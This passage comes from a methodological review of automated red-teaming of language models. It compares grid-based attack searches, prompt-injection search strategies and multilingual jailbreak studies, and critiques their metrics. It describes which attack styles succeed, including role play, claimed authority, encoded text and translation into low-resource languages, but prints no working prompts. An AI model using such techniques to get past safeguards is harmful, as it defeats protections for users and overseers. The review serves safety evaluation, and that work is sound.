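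That conclusion depends heavily on which targets they compared. Adding a proprietary frontier model as a sixth target raised the standard deviation for targets from 0.273 to 1.742. A difference of one standard deviation then changes the odds of success by a factor of about 5.7, enough to lower a 17% success rate to about 3.5%. The near-tie holds only for the five open models, which were about equally easy to attack. The domain figure is also uncertain, because it comes from only three domains.

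The comparison also leaves out the four instruction properties. Together they account for a variance of 0.228 in the statistical model's predictions, about three times the 0.074 for the choice among the five open targets. This suggests that wording can matter more than the choice among similar target models, although most of these properties weren't assigned at random. The full statistical model explains only about 10% of the variation in outcomes.

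### Specificity and topic change together

A more serious problem is that the topic changes along with the level of specificity. "Autonomy harm" means losing control over one's decisions or identity, but the instructions at the next level ask for copyright violations, which are a different sort of harm. Attacks on autonomy might succeed less often at high specificity because the target is good at refusing to reproduce a novel, not because the instructions are precise. To separate the effects of topic and specificity, an experiment would need to test several specific topics under each broad heading and compare their average success rate with the rate for the heading itself.

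The attacker also generated off-topic prompts. Feffer and colleagues list some from before refinement. Under autonomy harm, one requested an explanation of climate change. Under copyright, one requested instructions for making an illegal drug, and another requested the first page of the US Constitution, which is in the public domain. The judge's rubric covers violations of ethical, legal or safety guidelines in general, so a useful answer about drugs could count as a success for autonomy harm.

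This matters less if we only want to know the effect of organisers putting a certain heading in the instructions, since drift is part of that effect. But the 15.3% for the most specific autonomy instructions doesn't measure how easily the targets violate copyright.

### Length, examples and definitions

Instruction length had the strongest statistical association with attack success. Attacks from short instructions succeeded 18.0% of the time, those from medium-length instructions 14.9%, and those from long ones 19.2%. The success rate was higher when the instructions included examples (21.7%, compared with 14.4% without) and lower when they included definitions of harm (15.1%, compared with 18.7% without). Feffer and colleagues suggest that an example gives the attacker something to imitate, while a definition may trigger a refusal.

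This is weaker evidence than the results on specificity, because the researchers recorded these properties rather than assigning them. Only the Anthropic and UK AI Security Institute texts contain examples, so the comparison is between those two texts and three others that differ from them in many other ways. For instance, the Gray Swan text describes a security assessment of computer systems, and when GLM-4.7-Flash followed its physical-harm version, it wrote prompts about checking whether a roof hatch opens without a key. Adding examples to that text might not have helped much. Feffer and colleagues acknowledge the confounding.

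### Replication with a frontier model

Feffer and colleagues repeated the work with a proprietary frontier model, whose name they withhold during peer review. They first used it as a target for the original attacks. Fewer attacks succeeded against it, but adding its results to those of the other five targets did not change the direction of any effect. The result was weaker for the frontier model alone. Specificity was barely significant (p = 0.047), and length, the strongest predictor in the main experiment, had no significant effect (p = 0.328).

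They then used a version of the frontier model as the attacker. It rewrote the instructions and generated a new set of attacks, which they tested on the three Mistral models and the frontier model. More attacks succeeded than with GLM-4.7-Flash. Low specificity again did best and medium worst, and the effect was highly significant.

The effects of examples and definitions were less robust. With the original statistical model, neither remained significant (p = 0.083 and p = 0.182). Both became highly significant when the researchers removed the term for the source text. They removed it because each property is constant within a text, which makes the property's effect hard to separate from the text's. But removing the term doesn't separate them either, so the significant results may reflect other differences between the texts.

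The replication also helps address the main experiment's reliance on a single attacker, a limitation because attackers can differ a great deal. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, which, like *AutoPI*, studies prompt injection, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) found that every target they tested became significantly less resistant as the attacker became more capable.

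Their attacker is a group of AI agents that share notes and see one another's best attempts. Each team starts with a described strategy, but its agents may abandon it. A named category might affect such a group less than it affects GLM-4.7-Flash, because the group can learn from what works and move away from its starting point. The frontier replication's results support a similar effect of specificity for two attackers, but they can't settle this question because both attackers wrote their attacks directly from the instructions.

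### Success rates and distinct failures

Feffer and colleagues measured how often attacks succeeded, but not how many different weaknesses they revealed. Suppose 12 of 100 attacks succeed when the instructions name a single poison, and 15 of 100 succeed when the instructions name physical harm. The success rates are close, but the 12 successes might all reveal the same weakness and the 15 might reveal ten. Two sets of instructions could also lead to attacks that succeed equally often but reveal no weaknesses in common.

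A few examples show how instructions change the content of attacks. With the target, risk domain and specificity held fixed, the Gray Swan text led to an attack that cast the target as a community moderator searching a forum for people in distress, while the Anthropic text led to one that cast it as a therapist talking to a client. The attacks clearly differ, but a handful of examples can't show how often such differences occur or whether the target fails in different ways.

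*AutoPI* comes closer to measuring variety. It compares two searches against Qwen3.6-35B that use the same attacker model and up to 529 attempts per scenario. One search starts from a strong handwritten attack and keeps reworking it. The other works through a list of attack techniques, then reworks the attempts that failed.

| Search | Scenarios broken | Techniques that succeeded, out of 34 |
|---|---|---|
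| Reworks a strong attack | 67.0% | 20 |
| Works through the list | 42.9% | 31 |

The search that used the list had a lower success rate but found many more techniques that worked. It had found 24 after 100 attempts and kept finding new ones, while the search with the reworked attack had found all 20 of its techniques by then. Together, the two searches broke 70.6% of the scenarios. By subtraction, 39.3% were broken by both, 27.7% only by the reworked attack, and 3.6% only by the search that used the list. Using the list therefore added many techniques but only a few scenarios that the other search hadn't already broken.

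We can't attribute the whole difference to the categories, because the searches also had different starting points. The strong starting attack seems to explain much of the gap in success rate. On another benchmark, the same starting attack broke none of the 41 scenarios when reused unchanged. Reworking it broke 12, and working through the list broke 14. The technique counts are also somewhat biased towards the list, because a language model sorted the successful attacks with the same taxonomy that had guided the search.

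*AutoPI* also cites a comparison from ASPIRE, another red-teaming system for AI agents. A search that built on earlier successes had a success rate of 45.5% and found 24 unique vulnerabilities. A search that only explored had a lower success rate, 40.0%, but found 81. ASPIRE counted each combination of consequence, method and environment as one vulnerability, so these totals also depend on how it divided the attack space.

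### Confining the attacker to one technique

*AutoPI* cites Google DeepMind's safety and security report on Gemini 4 Argon as the source of the Gemini 3.8 Flash figures mentioned earlier (60% survival against a general attacker, 36% against one confined to a single technique).

The attacker therefore broke 40% of scenarios when free to choose and 64% when confined, so confinement multiplied its odds of success by about 2.7. The figure for a change of risk domain is 1.24, but the two aren't directly comparable because Feffer and colleagues count individual attacks, while the Gemini result counts scenarios that the attacker could try many times.

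The technique may also have been chosen because it worked unusually well. If researchers confine an attacker to each of 20 techniques and report the best result, they'll probably find one that beats the general search. That gap would be real, but most of the restrictions might still lower the success rate. *AutoPI* also doesn't make clear whether the confined attacker had the same 150 attempts as the general one.

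Even so, the result suggests a practical check after a general search. Testers can use part of their budget to try techniques one at a time and see whether any of them breaks scenarios that the general search couldn't.

### Personas and human testers

A model playing a worried parent may also write different attacks from one playing a security professional, even if both have the same list of harms. Feffer and colleagues kept the testers' stated expertise fixed, so their results don't measure the effect of persona. A fair test would change only the description of the tester and keep the risk categories, examples, length and number of attempts the same. It would also need to compare the kinds of failure found, since two personas could succeed equally often in different ways.

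The effect on human testers is also uncertain. Feffer and colleagues cite research on creative tasks which found that telling people to "be creative" can help them produce ideas, depending on the rest of the instructions. They also cite evidence of a trade-off between how much information people receive and how varied their ideas are. The same trade-off could apply to red-teaming.

Feffer and colleagues' experiment can't show whether it does, because they gave a language model instructions meant for people. Human testers can ask the organisers what a category means, get bored with it, or decide something outside the list looks more interesting. They also work under different incentives. The KAIST study paid its participants $38, while the Gray Swan exercise paid professionals $2,000 for ten hours. Feffer and colleagues say simulations can't replace studies with people, and present theirs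 as a reason to run such studies.

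## Searches that fill a hand-chosen grid of categories

In a grid search, someone has to choose the axes before the first attack. Most published grid searches follow Rainbow Teaming, which combines a MAP-Elites archive with a language model that rewrites attacks, but they don't all use the same axes. *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2025) trains attacker models to fill a grid of risk categories and attack styles. *Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety* (Mitra, 2026) sorts attacks by strategy, text encoding and length, with no risk axis. Munshi and colleagues also omit a risk axis and place each prompt on two numerical scales.

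| Search | Axes | How an attack gets its cell |
|---|---|---|
| Samvelyan and colleagues | Ten risk categories, ten attack styles | The search picks the cell before the attacker writes |
| *RainbowPlus* | Risk category, attack style | The same, but a cell can hold many attacks |
| Wang and colleagues | Risk category, attack style | The search picks a cell, then classifiers check the result |
| Munshi and colleagues | Indirectness and claimed authority, 25 steps each | A language model rates the finished prompt |
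| Mitra | Six strategies, six encodings, six length brackets | The search picks strategy and encoding; length follows from the prompt |

### Rainbow Teaming's hundred cells

The attack styles in Rainbow Teaming include slang, misspellings, role play, emotional manipulation, hypotheticals and historical scenarios. To make each new attack, the attacker model rewrites an old one twice, first to fit the new risk category and then to fit the new style.

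After 2,000 iterations, GPT-4 judged about 92% of the stored attacks successful against Llama 2-chat 7B and Llama 3-Instruct 8B, and 98% successful against Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B. These rates cover only the 100 attacks left in the archive. Each iteration handles a batch of prompts, usually 16 or 32, so a run produces 32,000 to 64,000 candidates, or several hundred per cell. The 92% therefore means that a long search found a working attack for nearly every cell, not that a typical attack succeeds 92% of the time.

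It is also weaker evidence about the labels than it seems, because the judge that decides which attack to keep is given only the responses and can't detect when a "slang" attack contains no slang. Llama Guard does check the risk category at the end, but on Llama 2-chat 7B it gave a higher success rate (95%) than GPT-4 did, despite its stricter rule. Llama Guard seems to label responses unsafe more readily. On 100 responses that people also rated, it labelled 77% unsafe, compared with 66% for GPT-4 and 70% for the people. The search also used Llama Guard's scores to decide which cells needed more attempts, which may have raised the success rate it gave.

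A grid filled with attacks on one model can be nearly useless against another. When Samvelyan and colleagues sent the attacks they had built against Mistral 7B to Llama 2-chat 7B, the success rate fell from 96% to 1%. In the other direction, attacks built against Llama 2-chat 7B succeeded 95% of the time on that model and 64% of the time on Mistral. Both sets of archives have the same hundred labels and look about equally full, so you can't tell much from the labels about how strong the attacks are.

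### Reusing attacks across cells

Two ablations, each removing one part of the method, tested how much the search gains from reusing old attacks. In the first, called "no stepping stones", the attacker ignored the archive and wrote every attack from scratch. In the second, it could rewrite an attack only for the cell that attack already occupied, which amounts to a hundred separate searches. Both had lower success rates than the full method.

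The researchers repeated the first ablation on a different task, which was to find trivia questions that a model gets wrong. The grid's axes were topic, question word and question length. With reuse, the search filled 97% of the grid and the stored questions had a mean score of 0.91, compared with 90% and 0.79 without reuse. Many of the cells left empty without reuse were for short questions.

Both ablations keep the cell borders fixed, so neither measures the effect of choosing different axes. But the second supports part of the theory, because attacks for one cell help to fill another. The axes can therefore influence the search through the rewrites they require.

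### One attack in many cells

Rainbow Teaming's categories overlap. A role play set in the past fits both "role play" and "historical scenario", and many requests about hacking also concern criminal planning. The same attack, barely changed, can therefore occupy several cells. To limit this, the search discards a rewritten prompt if its wording is too close to that of the prompt it was based on. This filter removes about 24% of rewrites.

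Samvelyan and colleagues ran the search against one target three times with the filter and three times without it. Self-BLEU measures how much the prompts in a collection share word sequences, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for complete overlap. The compression ratio is how much the collection shrinks when compressed, so repetitive text has a higher ratio.

| | With the filter | Without the filter |
|---|---|---|
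| Success rate of stored attacks | 92% | 99% |
| Self-BLEU | 0.42 | 0.79 |
| Compression ratio | 3.1 | 6.35 |

Without the filter, the search found a few very effective attacks and copied them across the grid. The resulting archive looks better if judged only by success rate and grid coverage, but it contains much less variety. This shows that a search can fill 100 cells without finding 100 different attacks. The comparison is the clearest controlled result among the grid searches because it keeps the target, axes and judge the same.

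The filter compares a new prompt only with its parent, so two prompts in distant cells can still be near copies of each other. It also compares only wording, so an attacker could reword the same trick for every cell and pass easily. The archive would then score as varied on self-BLEU.

### A finer risk axis

In a further experiment, the researchers replaced the ten risk categories with 100 specific harmful requests from a benchmark called JailbreakBench and kept the ten styles, giving 1,000 prompts. A prompt succeeded if the target gave a harmful response in any of four attempts. Llama Guard flagged 66 successes, covering 41 of the 100 requests, while JailbreakBench's own classifier flagged only 8, covering 7.

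The success rate was under 7% by the more generous count, compared with 90% or more for the Llama models on the broad grid. A broad category, unlike a list of specific requests, lets the attacker settle on whatever the target is bad at refusing. For example, if a model gives careless answers about minor scams but never helps with identity theft, the search can still fill the fraud row.

The comparison is imperfect because ten times as many cells probably meant fewer attempts at each, and the judges had to recognise one particular behaviour instead of a general category. Samvelyan and colleagues say their open-ended search is less likely to find an attack for a specific request. Still, a summary of how well the same method breaks safety training could cite either "92% of cells" or "7% of prompts".

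### Training on one set of archives

The researchers also used the grid to make a model more resistant to attack. They built 15 archives of attacks against Llama 2-chat 7B, trained the model to refuse the attacks in 12 of them, and tested it on the 300 attacks in the other three. The success rate of these unseen attacks fell from 92% to 0.3%.

Then they ran the search again on the retrained model, with the same grid, and 39% of the attacks it stored succeeded. That is much lower than the original 92%, but far higher than the 0.3% for the unseen attacks. The unseen attacks resembled the training set because both came from the same search against the original model, while a new search could find weaknesses that remained after retraining. So even within fixed categories, a set of stored attacks poorly represents all the attacks those categories contain.

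### Rewarding the attacker for landing in the right cell

Wang and colleagues call their method QDRT. Instead of storing prompts alone, it trains several small attacker models, each responsible for some of the attack styles. In training, the method names a risk category c and a style s, the attacker writes a prompt x, and the target gives a response y. The reward is

r(c, s, x) = average over responses y of [P(c | x, y) · P(s | x) · harm(x, y)].

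The reward is the product of three factors: a classifier's probability that the exchange belongs to the requested risk category, the probability that the prompt has the requested style, and a harm score from 0 to 1. If these are 0.8, 0.5 and 0.9, the reward is 0.36. Suppose another prompt has the same risk-category probability and harm score, but the classifier gives it only a 5% chance of having the requested style. Its reward is 0.036, so the attacker learns to avoid it even though it is just as harmful.

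The method therefore assigns the attacker a category and then measures whether its prompt fits, which removes one weakness of Rainbow Teaming. The results below show coverage before the slash and QD-score after it. A cell counts as "reached" if it holds a prompt, no matter how harmless the response is.

| Attacker | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on example attacks, cell not named | 60% / 52.2 | 69% / 51.9 | 73% / 80.0 |
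| Fine-tuned on example attacks, cell named | 75% / 64.0 | 83% / 66.3 | 82% / 101.1 |
| REINFORCE, rewarded for harm | 58% / 64.4 | 60% / 68.9 | 66% / 80.3 |
| GFlowNets, rewarded for harm but built to keep variety | 81% / 89.0 | 75% / 73.4 | 79% / 97.3 |
| QDRT | 97% / 101.3 | 99% / 95.2 | 97% / 129.6 |

Wang and colleagues claim a 19.33% improvement in coverage over the best earlier method. This is the average gap between the last two rows in percentage points (16, 24 and 18). Their 22.13% improvement in QD-score is also an average gap in points, not a percentage increase.

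Training rewarded QDRT for attacks that landed in the named risk category and style, and the researchers then measured coverage by counting the combinations of risk category and style it had reached. Llama Guard 3 supplied the harm and risk-category scores for both the reward and the count. GFlowNets was never rewarded for matching a named category or style. The coverage gain therefore shows that training can steer an attacker across a chosen grid, which is useful if the grid is the right one. It isn't evidence that QDRT finds more kinds of weakness by some other standard, such as language, topic within a risk category, or the reason the target failed. Sorting both sets of attacks along an axis that neither method had been trained on would test that.

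Dividing QD-score by coverage roughly measures how harmful the attacks in the filled cells are. On this measure, QDRT's attacks score about 5% lower than GFlowNets' attacks on Llama, 2% lower on Gemma and 8% higher on Qwen. QDRT's higher QD-score on Llama and Gemma therefore comes entirely from filling more cells.

Two other comparisons in the table may be more informative. With the same example attacks, naming the cell during fine-tuning raised coverage by 9 to 15 points. That alone was enough to match GFlowNets on average (80% against 78%), which fits the theory that a category's name strongly influences which attacks the model writes. The REINFORCE attacker was optimised only for harm, which seems to have made its attacks repetitive. It covered fewer cells than the model fine-tuned without cell names, though its QD-score was slightly to considerably higher.

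### More attacks per cell, and more axes

*RainbowPlus* keeps every attack whose harm score passes a threshold. Against Ministral 8B it stored 10,418 prompts on average, while its version of Rainbow Teaming stored 100, which is the size of the grid. The hundredfold difference therefore comes mostly from the storage rule.

*RainbowPlus* reports a textual diversity of 0.84 (one minus self-BLEU) for both methods. But it calculated its own figure from only the best prompt in each cell, because comparing all 10,418 prompts would have taken too long. Its 0.84 therefore describes about a hundred prompts, and doesn't show whether the other ten thousand are varied or are light rewrites of those.

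Ruby Teaming (Han, Bhardwaj and Poria, 2024) adds a third axis to the two in Rainbow Teaming. Wang and colleagues describe this axis as a memory cache, so it concerns the history of the search, whereas the other two describe the type of harm and the way of asking. An axis like this can help a search avoid repeating itself without making its results easier for a safety team to interpret.

*Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models* points to speciation as another way to protect variety. In evolutionary computing generally, speciation means grouping candidates by similarity and letting them compete mainly within their own group. A weak but unusual attack can then survive, as it would in an empty grid cell. Researchers don't have to list the groups beforehand, but they still have to choose the similarity measure, which determines which attacks count as the same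 kind.

Samvelyan and colleagues and *RainbowPlus* both name hand-set axes as a limitation and suggest finding axes automatically, an approach with problems of its own.

### A map without risk categories

Munshi and colleagues study how a target's behaviour changes with the way a request is framed. Their first axis runs from direct requests to heavily metaphorical or hypothetical ones, and their second from no claimed authority to that of an administrator or expert. Each axis has 25 steps, giving 625 cells. The descriptor is measured, because GPT-5-Mini rates every finished prompt from 0 to 1 on both axes.

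Two judge models score the response for ten types of harm, including violence, fraud, self-harm, malware and privacy violations. The prompt's score is the highest of the ten. Suppose one response scores 0.9 for fraud and 0.1 for self-harm, and another scores 0.1 for fraud and 0.9 for self-harm. Both prompts get 0.9, and the map doesn't show that the harms differ. Prompts with the same degree of indirectness and authority compete for one cell, so the search may discard the only self-harm attack in the area because a fraud attack scored slightly higher.

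The map can thus show a developer that claims of authority weaken a model's refusals, but not which harms the model then assists with. Rainbow Teaming's grid has nearly the opposite gap. It separates fraud from self-harm but puts mild and strong appeals to authority in a single category.

The definition of harm also affects how many failures the map shows. The researchers repeated the search with an ordinary toxicity classifier in place of the ten scores. Coverage hardly changed, but the number of failing cells fell from 370 to 288 for Llama-3-8B and from 146 to 103 for GPT-OSS-20B. They explain that toxicity classifiers often miss harmful content written in a neutral tone, such as misinformation or technical help with an attack.

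### Coverage and danger

Each main search used 15,000 queries and started from 100 varied prompts. A cell counts as failing if its best prompt scored above 0.5.

| Target | Filled cells, of 625 | Failing cells | Mean score of filled cells | QD-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 394 (63%) | 370 | 0.93 | 366.9 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 227 (36%) | 146 | 0.73 | 165.8 |
| GPT-5-Mini | 452 (72%) | 0 | 0.47 | 213.2 |

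GPT-5-Mini has the highest coverage of any target but no failing cells. It also has a higher QD-score than GPT-OSS-20B, because its hundreds of middling cell scores add up to more than GPT-OSS-20B's smaller number of serious failures. Ranking the two models by either coverage or QD-score would therefore wrongly make GPT-5-Mini look more dangerous.

Coverage can also give a misleading comparison of search methods. On GPT-OSS-20B, the PAIR attacker filled 395 cells (63%) and MAP-Elites filled 227 (36%), but only 73 of PAIR's cells were failures, compared with 146 for MAP-Elites. PAIR did better at trying many combinations of indirectness and authority, but MAP-Elites found twice as many failures.

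Coverage depends heavily on the target, even though the axes describe the prompt. One reason may be that a prompt must score at least 0.05 to fill an empty cell. A cell where every prompt drew a completely harmless response therefore looks the same as one that was never tried. Some of the empty cells on GPT-OSS-20B's map might be places where the model responded safely. They can't all be, if the same rule applied to PAIR, because PAIR filled many more cells on the same model.

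GPT-5-Mini's middling scores also need careful interpretation. Its highest score was exactly 0.50, and a cell fails only above that. The final score gives equal weight to the judges' verdict (safe or unsafe) and a confidence score. If the formula simply averages the two, a response that both judges call safe can't score above 0.5, however high the confidence score, which could explain the ceiling. The count of zero failures would then be more convincing, but 0.47 would be a poor measure of how harmful the responses were.

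A third measure, the share of filled cells that fail, can hide a real improvement. Munshi and colleagues tested several defences on Llama-3-8B, including one that rewrites prompts according to a set of principles. This defence cut coverage from 63% to 18.7% and the number of failing cells from 370 to about 107, but the share of filled cells that failed fell only from 93.9% to 91.5%. In the researchers' cell-by-cell comparison, only 27.3% of the original failing cells still failed. It is unclear whether the cells that were no longer filled were safe or just harder to reach in 15,000 queries.

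### Bands in the maps

All three maps have horizontal bands, narrow ranges of claimed authority where the harm score changes abruptly. For Llama-3-8B, the score dips at authority levels of about 0.35, 0.55 and 0.80. Munshi and colleagues take the bands as a sign that models recognise authority in discrete steps.

The bands could also come from the model that rates the prompts. Language models asked for a number between 0 and 1 tend to give round ones. If GPT-5-Mini always answered in multiples of 0.05, it would have only 21 possible values for 25 rows of width 0.04, and the rows starting at 0.16, 0.36, 0.56 and 0.76 would stay empty. Three of these are next to the reported dips. Depending on how the plotting software treats missing cells, an empty row could appear as a channel of low harm.

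This is only a possibility, and it can't be the full explanation. A rater that gave only multiples of 0.05 could fill at most 21 × 21 = 441 cells, but the search against GPT-5-Mini filled 452, so the rater must sometimes have given other values. A strong preference for round numbers would still leave some rows much emptier than others, and the search would have had fewer chances to find a good attack in the emptier rows.

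The bands in all three targets may reflect a shared sensitivity to authority, but they could also come from the rater, which was the same for all three. The rater, GPT-5-Mini, also rewrote the attacks and was one of the targets, which makes these influences harder to separate. A simple check would be to sort the same prompts into 20 or 30 steps instead of 25, or to have another model rate them. If the bands come from the targets, they should stay at roughly the same authority levels. A defence should not be based on bands that move when the grid or rater changes.

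### Strategy, encoding and length

Mitra's search builds each attack from one of six strategies, such as role play, an appeal to authority or a hypothetical framing, and one of six encodings, which disguise the text or leave it plain. Combined with six length brackets, these give a grid of 216 cells. Every attack uses the same placeholder request for help with something harmful, without specifying the harm, so neither the grid nor the attacks themselves can show whether a model is weaker on fraud or on self-harm.

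The search filled 36 cells, or 16.7%, and stopped reaching new ones after about 20 of its 30 generations. Mitra takes the plateau to mean that the budget was large enough for this space. The low coverage may come from how the axes overlap. There are 36 combinations of strategy and encoding, and when the request never changes, those two choices largely fix the prompt's length, so most length brackets might be out of reach for a given combination. "Encoding" is also one of the six strategies, and combining it with plain text makes little sense. The same attacks could have produced much higher coverage on a grid with two axes instead of three.

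The axes did reveal differences between targets. Hypothetical framing worked on GPT-4o-mini and direct requests didn't, while the reverse was true for Gemini 2.0 Flash. The successful attacks on both models used disguised text. Every strategy got the same middle score, 0.4, against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The judge, which looks for typical refusal phrases, gives this score to ambiguous responses.

Mitra points out that a flat result like Claude's stops a grid search from making progress, because no attack scores better than another. Mitra doesn't claim that the model would resist a larger search. A judge with a finer scale might have found differences between those responses. Mitra also checked 50 responses from all the models by hand and estimated that the judge misclassified about 12%, mainly by scoring ambiguous responses as refusals.

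### Different axes, and different everything else

These searches illustrate how axes shape results, but they can't isolate the effect of the axes because they also differ in targets, attackers, judges and budgets. Mitra's search sent about 900 prompts to each of its main targets, Munshi and colleagues used 15,000 queries, and a Rainbow Teaming run produced tens of thousands of candidates.

Differences in setup can greatly change the results even when the axes stay the same. *RainbowPlus* ran its own version of Rainbow Teaming against Llama-3.1-8B, with risk category and attack style as the axes. Between 36% and 47% of the stored attacks succeeded, depending on the starting prompts. Samvelyan and colleagues had reported about 92% for the closely related Llama 3-Instruct 8B. The rerun used a much smaller attacker model, half as many iterations and a different judge. Its success rate on Gemma-2-9B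 was between 3% and 14%.

The target's instructions also affect the results. When Samvelyan and colleagues gave Llama 2-chat 7B a standing instruction that stressed safety, the success rate, as judged by GPT-4, fell from 92% to 51%. Results also vary by chance from run to run. Munshi and colleagues ran smaller searches of 3,000 queries on five further models, three times each. They found an average of 128 failing cells for Llama 4 Maverick, with a standard deviation of 84, and an average of 85 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, with a standard deviation of 1.2. With a spread as wide as Maverick's, a single run on each of two grids would give almost no evidence about which grid was better.

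One model, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 Instruct, appears in both of the main grids. Samvelyan and colleagues found failures in about 92% of cells, across ten kinds of harm. Munshi and colleagues found failures in 94% of filled cells, covering most levels of indirectness and authority, but 231 cells were left blank. Neither archive shows how many of its attacks exploit weaknesses that the other also found.

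## Comparisons across languages

Language allows a cleaner comparison than most axes, because a researcher can translate one request, send every version to the same target, and see which versions it refuses. But language can serve as two different axes. It is an attack style when an attacker takes a request that the target refuses in English and runs it through a translation service to get past the refusal. It can also stand for a population of users, who write about their own politicians, drugs, slurs and rumours. *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) draws a similar distinction between "intentional" attackers and "unintentional" users, who ask in their own language and get an unsafe answer without trying to bypass any safeguards.

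Translating English attacks shows whether refusals carry over to other languages. Since the request stays the same, a difference in failure rates probably comes from the language or the translation. But translation can't add a harm that was missing from the English list. *Anecdoctoring* (2025) makes this point about disinformation, where the false claims vary by culture. *Beyond English and Evasion* (2026) makes a similar point about Chinese, where people evade filters with characters that sound alike, which translating an English prompt won't produce.

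Native speakers can write prompts that cover both gaps. For *The Multilingual Alignment Prism* (2024), speakers of eight languages wrote about 900 prompts in each language and labelled every harm "global" or "local". But the prompts then differ in content as well as language, so a higher failure rate in Hindi than in French might only mean that the Hindi writers' requests were harder to refuse.

A grid cell marked "Hindi" may be meant to cover attacks written in Hindi or harms specific to India. If the attacker model fills the cell by translating an English attack, the grid shows Hindi as covered even though nobody has tried any of those harms.

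### The first results, on GPT-4

*Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (Yong, Menghini and Bach, 2023) used Google Translate to translate 520 harmful requests into twelve languages, and people labelled GPT-4's replies. GPT-4's safeguards failed most often in low-resource languages, meaning those with little digital text to train on.

| Language | Complied | Refused | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
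| English | 1.0% | 99.0% | 0% |
| Zulu | 53.1% | 17.1% | 29.8% |
| Scots Gaelic | 43.1% | 45.2% | 11.7% |
| Hmong | 28.9% | 4.6% | 66.5% |
| Guarani | 16.0% | 18.3% | 65.8% |

An attacker who could try all four low-resource languages succeeded on 79% of requests, though with four tries per request against one in English. The combined rate would have been 53% if every request that succeeded in the other three languages had also succeeded in Zulu, and 84% if success in each language had been independent of the others. The successes therefore overlapped only slightly more than chance would predict, and testing Zulu alone would have missed many of them.

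Deng and colleagues had native speakers translate 315 requests into nine languages. GPT-4 gave unsafe answers to about 1% in English, 3.6% in the high-resource languages and 10.2% in the low-resource ones. Researchers group languages differently. Deng and colleagues count Bengali as low-resource and Yong and colleagues count it as mid-resource, although GPT-4 gave unsafe answers in Bengali at almost the same rate in both studies (12.7% and 13.3%).

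### Has the gap narrowed?

*TukaBench* (Akinode, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models in English and African languages. One part of the benchmark is a faithful translation of 100 English requests into seven African languages. For another part, native speakers first adapted the same requests to African settings, with local names and institutions, and translators then translated the adapted versions into each language. The table gives success rates for five of the models, with the African-language figures averaged over the seven languages.

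| Target | Original request, English | Original, African languages | Adapted request, English | Adapted, African languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3% | 15% | 23% | 28% |
| GPT-5.2 | 1% | 3% | 7% | 11% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2% | 32% | 17% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 4% | 11% | 8% |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 0% | 19% | 12% | 20% |

On the original requests, the gap shrank from 12 percentage points for GPT-4o to 2 for GPT-5.2. In isiXhosa, a close relative of Zulu, GPT-5.2 failed on 1 of the 100 requests. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller and cheaper model than Opus, still has something like the 2023 problem, with failure rates of 2% in English and 58% in Yoruba. With only 100 requests per language, differences of a few points mean little.

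Attacks in other languages succeed more often than attacks in English against some models and less often against others. Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, translated 200 requests into 59 languages. The average success rate against Olmo-3.1-32B rose from 0% in English to 13.7% in translation, but against Llama-3.3-70B it fell from 13.0% to 5.3%. The rates for Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-OSS-20B were at or below 0.5% both in English and in translation, though GPT-OSS-20B's were low partly because it refused many requests, including 32% of harmless ones with similar wording. *Helpful to a Fault* (2026), which studies longer attacks on AI agents, found Gemini 3 Flash easier to break in French, Ukrainian and Urdu than in English, and Qwen3-Next harder to break in Hindi and Telugu.

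So the 2023 rule that safeguards are weaker in lower-resource languages no longer holds for models in general. A developer has to measure its own model and can't infer the result from a competitor's.

### Local content

*TukaBench* measures the effect of a request's content separately from the effect of its language. Moving requests to an African setting while keeping them in English raised GPT-4o's failure rate from 3% to 23%. Translating the adapted requests added only 5 percentage points, and for Claude Opus 4.8, translation lowered the rate. Testers who know enough about Nigeria or Kenya could therefore find much of what looks like a language weakness by asking in English. However, Akinode and colleagues don't treat the adapted requests as equivalent to the originals, and some of the increase may come from the adapted requests' extra detail.

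A stricter swap gave the opposite result. In *ROK-FORTRESS*, Lee, Maurya and colleagues (2026) had experts replace the American names in 670 attacks tied to particular places or institutions with comparable Korean ones, keeping the intent the same. Each attack has four versions, in English or Korean and with an American or a Korean setting. Their harm score runs from 0 to 100 and weights each piece of dangerous information in the response by severity. In English, the Korean setting lowered the score for all 14 models. Translation into Korean also lowered it for most of them. The language effect averaged about 10 points and the setting effect about 4.

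The two results are compatible if it matters how the prompts were developed. The *ROK-FORTRESS* attackers had refined their prompts against American models, so changing the names or the language may have broken attacks that depended on exact wording. *TukaBench* has a similar bias in a further set of 343 prompts, which were written in English, filtered to remove those that GPT-5.2 easily refused, and then translated. Selecting prompts that work in English raises the English failure rate and makes other languages look safer by comparison.

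Local content can change which failures appear even where it doesn't raise the failure rate. Neuwinger and colleagues built templates with blanks for the harmful terms and filled them with either generic or local ones. The two versions broke models about equally often, but the Jaccard overlap between their successful requests (the number that succeeded in both versions divided by the number that succeeded in at least one) was only 0.40 to 0.45. If 100 requests succeeded in each version, about 60 would be shared and about 40 would be unique to each.

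Some of that mismatch is probably unrelated to culture. Many templates in the same dataset failed with some fillings and not others, so two generic fillings would also give different results. The generic–local overlap is therefore best compared with the overlap between two generic versions.

### Language combined with attack style and risk category

Lee and colleagues also removed the role play, emotional appeals and other tricks from their attacks, leaving only the request in one or two sentences. This table shows the average change from English to Korean.

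| Targets | Attacks with tricks | Direct requests |
|---|---|---|
| Five closed models | 4.0 points lower | 4.5 points lower |
| Five open models | 13.7 points lower | 6.0 points higher |

The first column of results uses the harm score and the second uses the share of requests the model complied with, so we can compare the directions of the differences but not their sizes. Closed models were more cautious in Korean with either prompt style. For open models, the direction depended on the style, so the direction of an average over both styles would depend on the mix of prompts.

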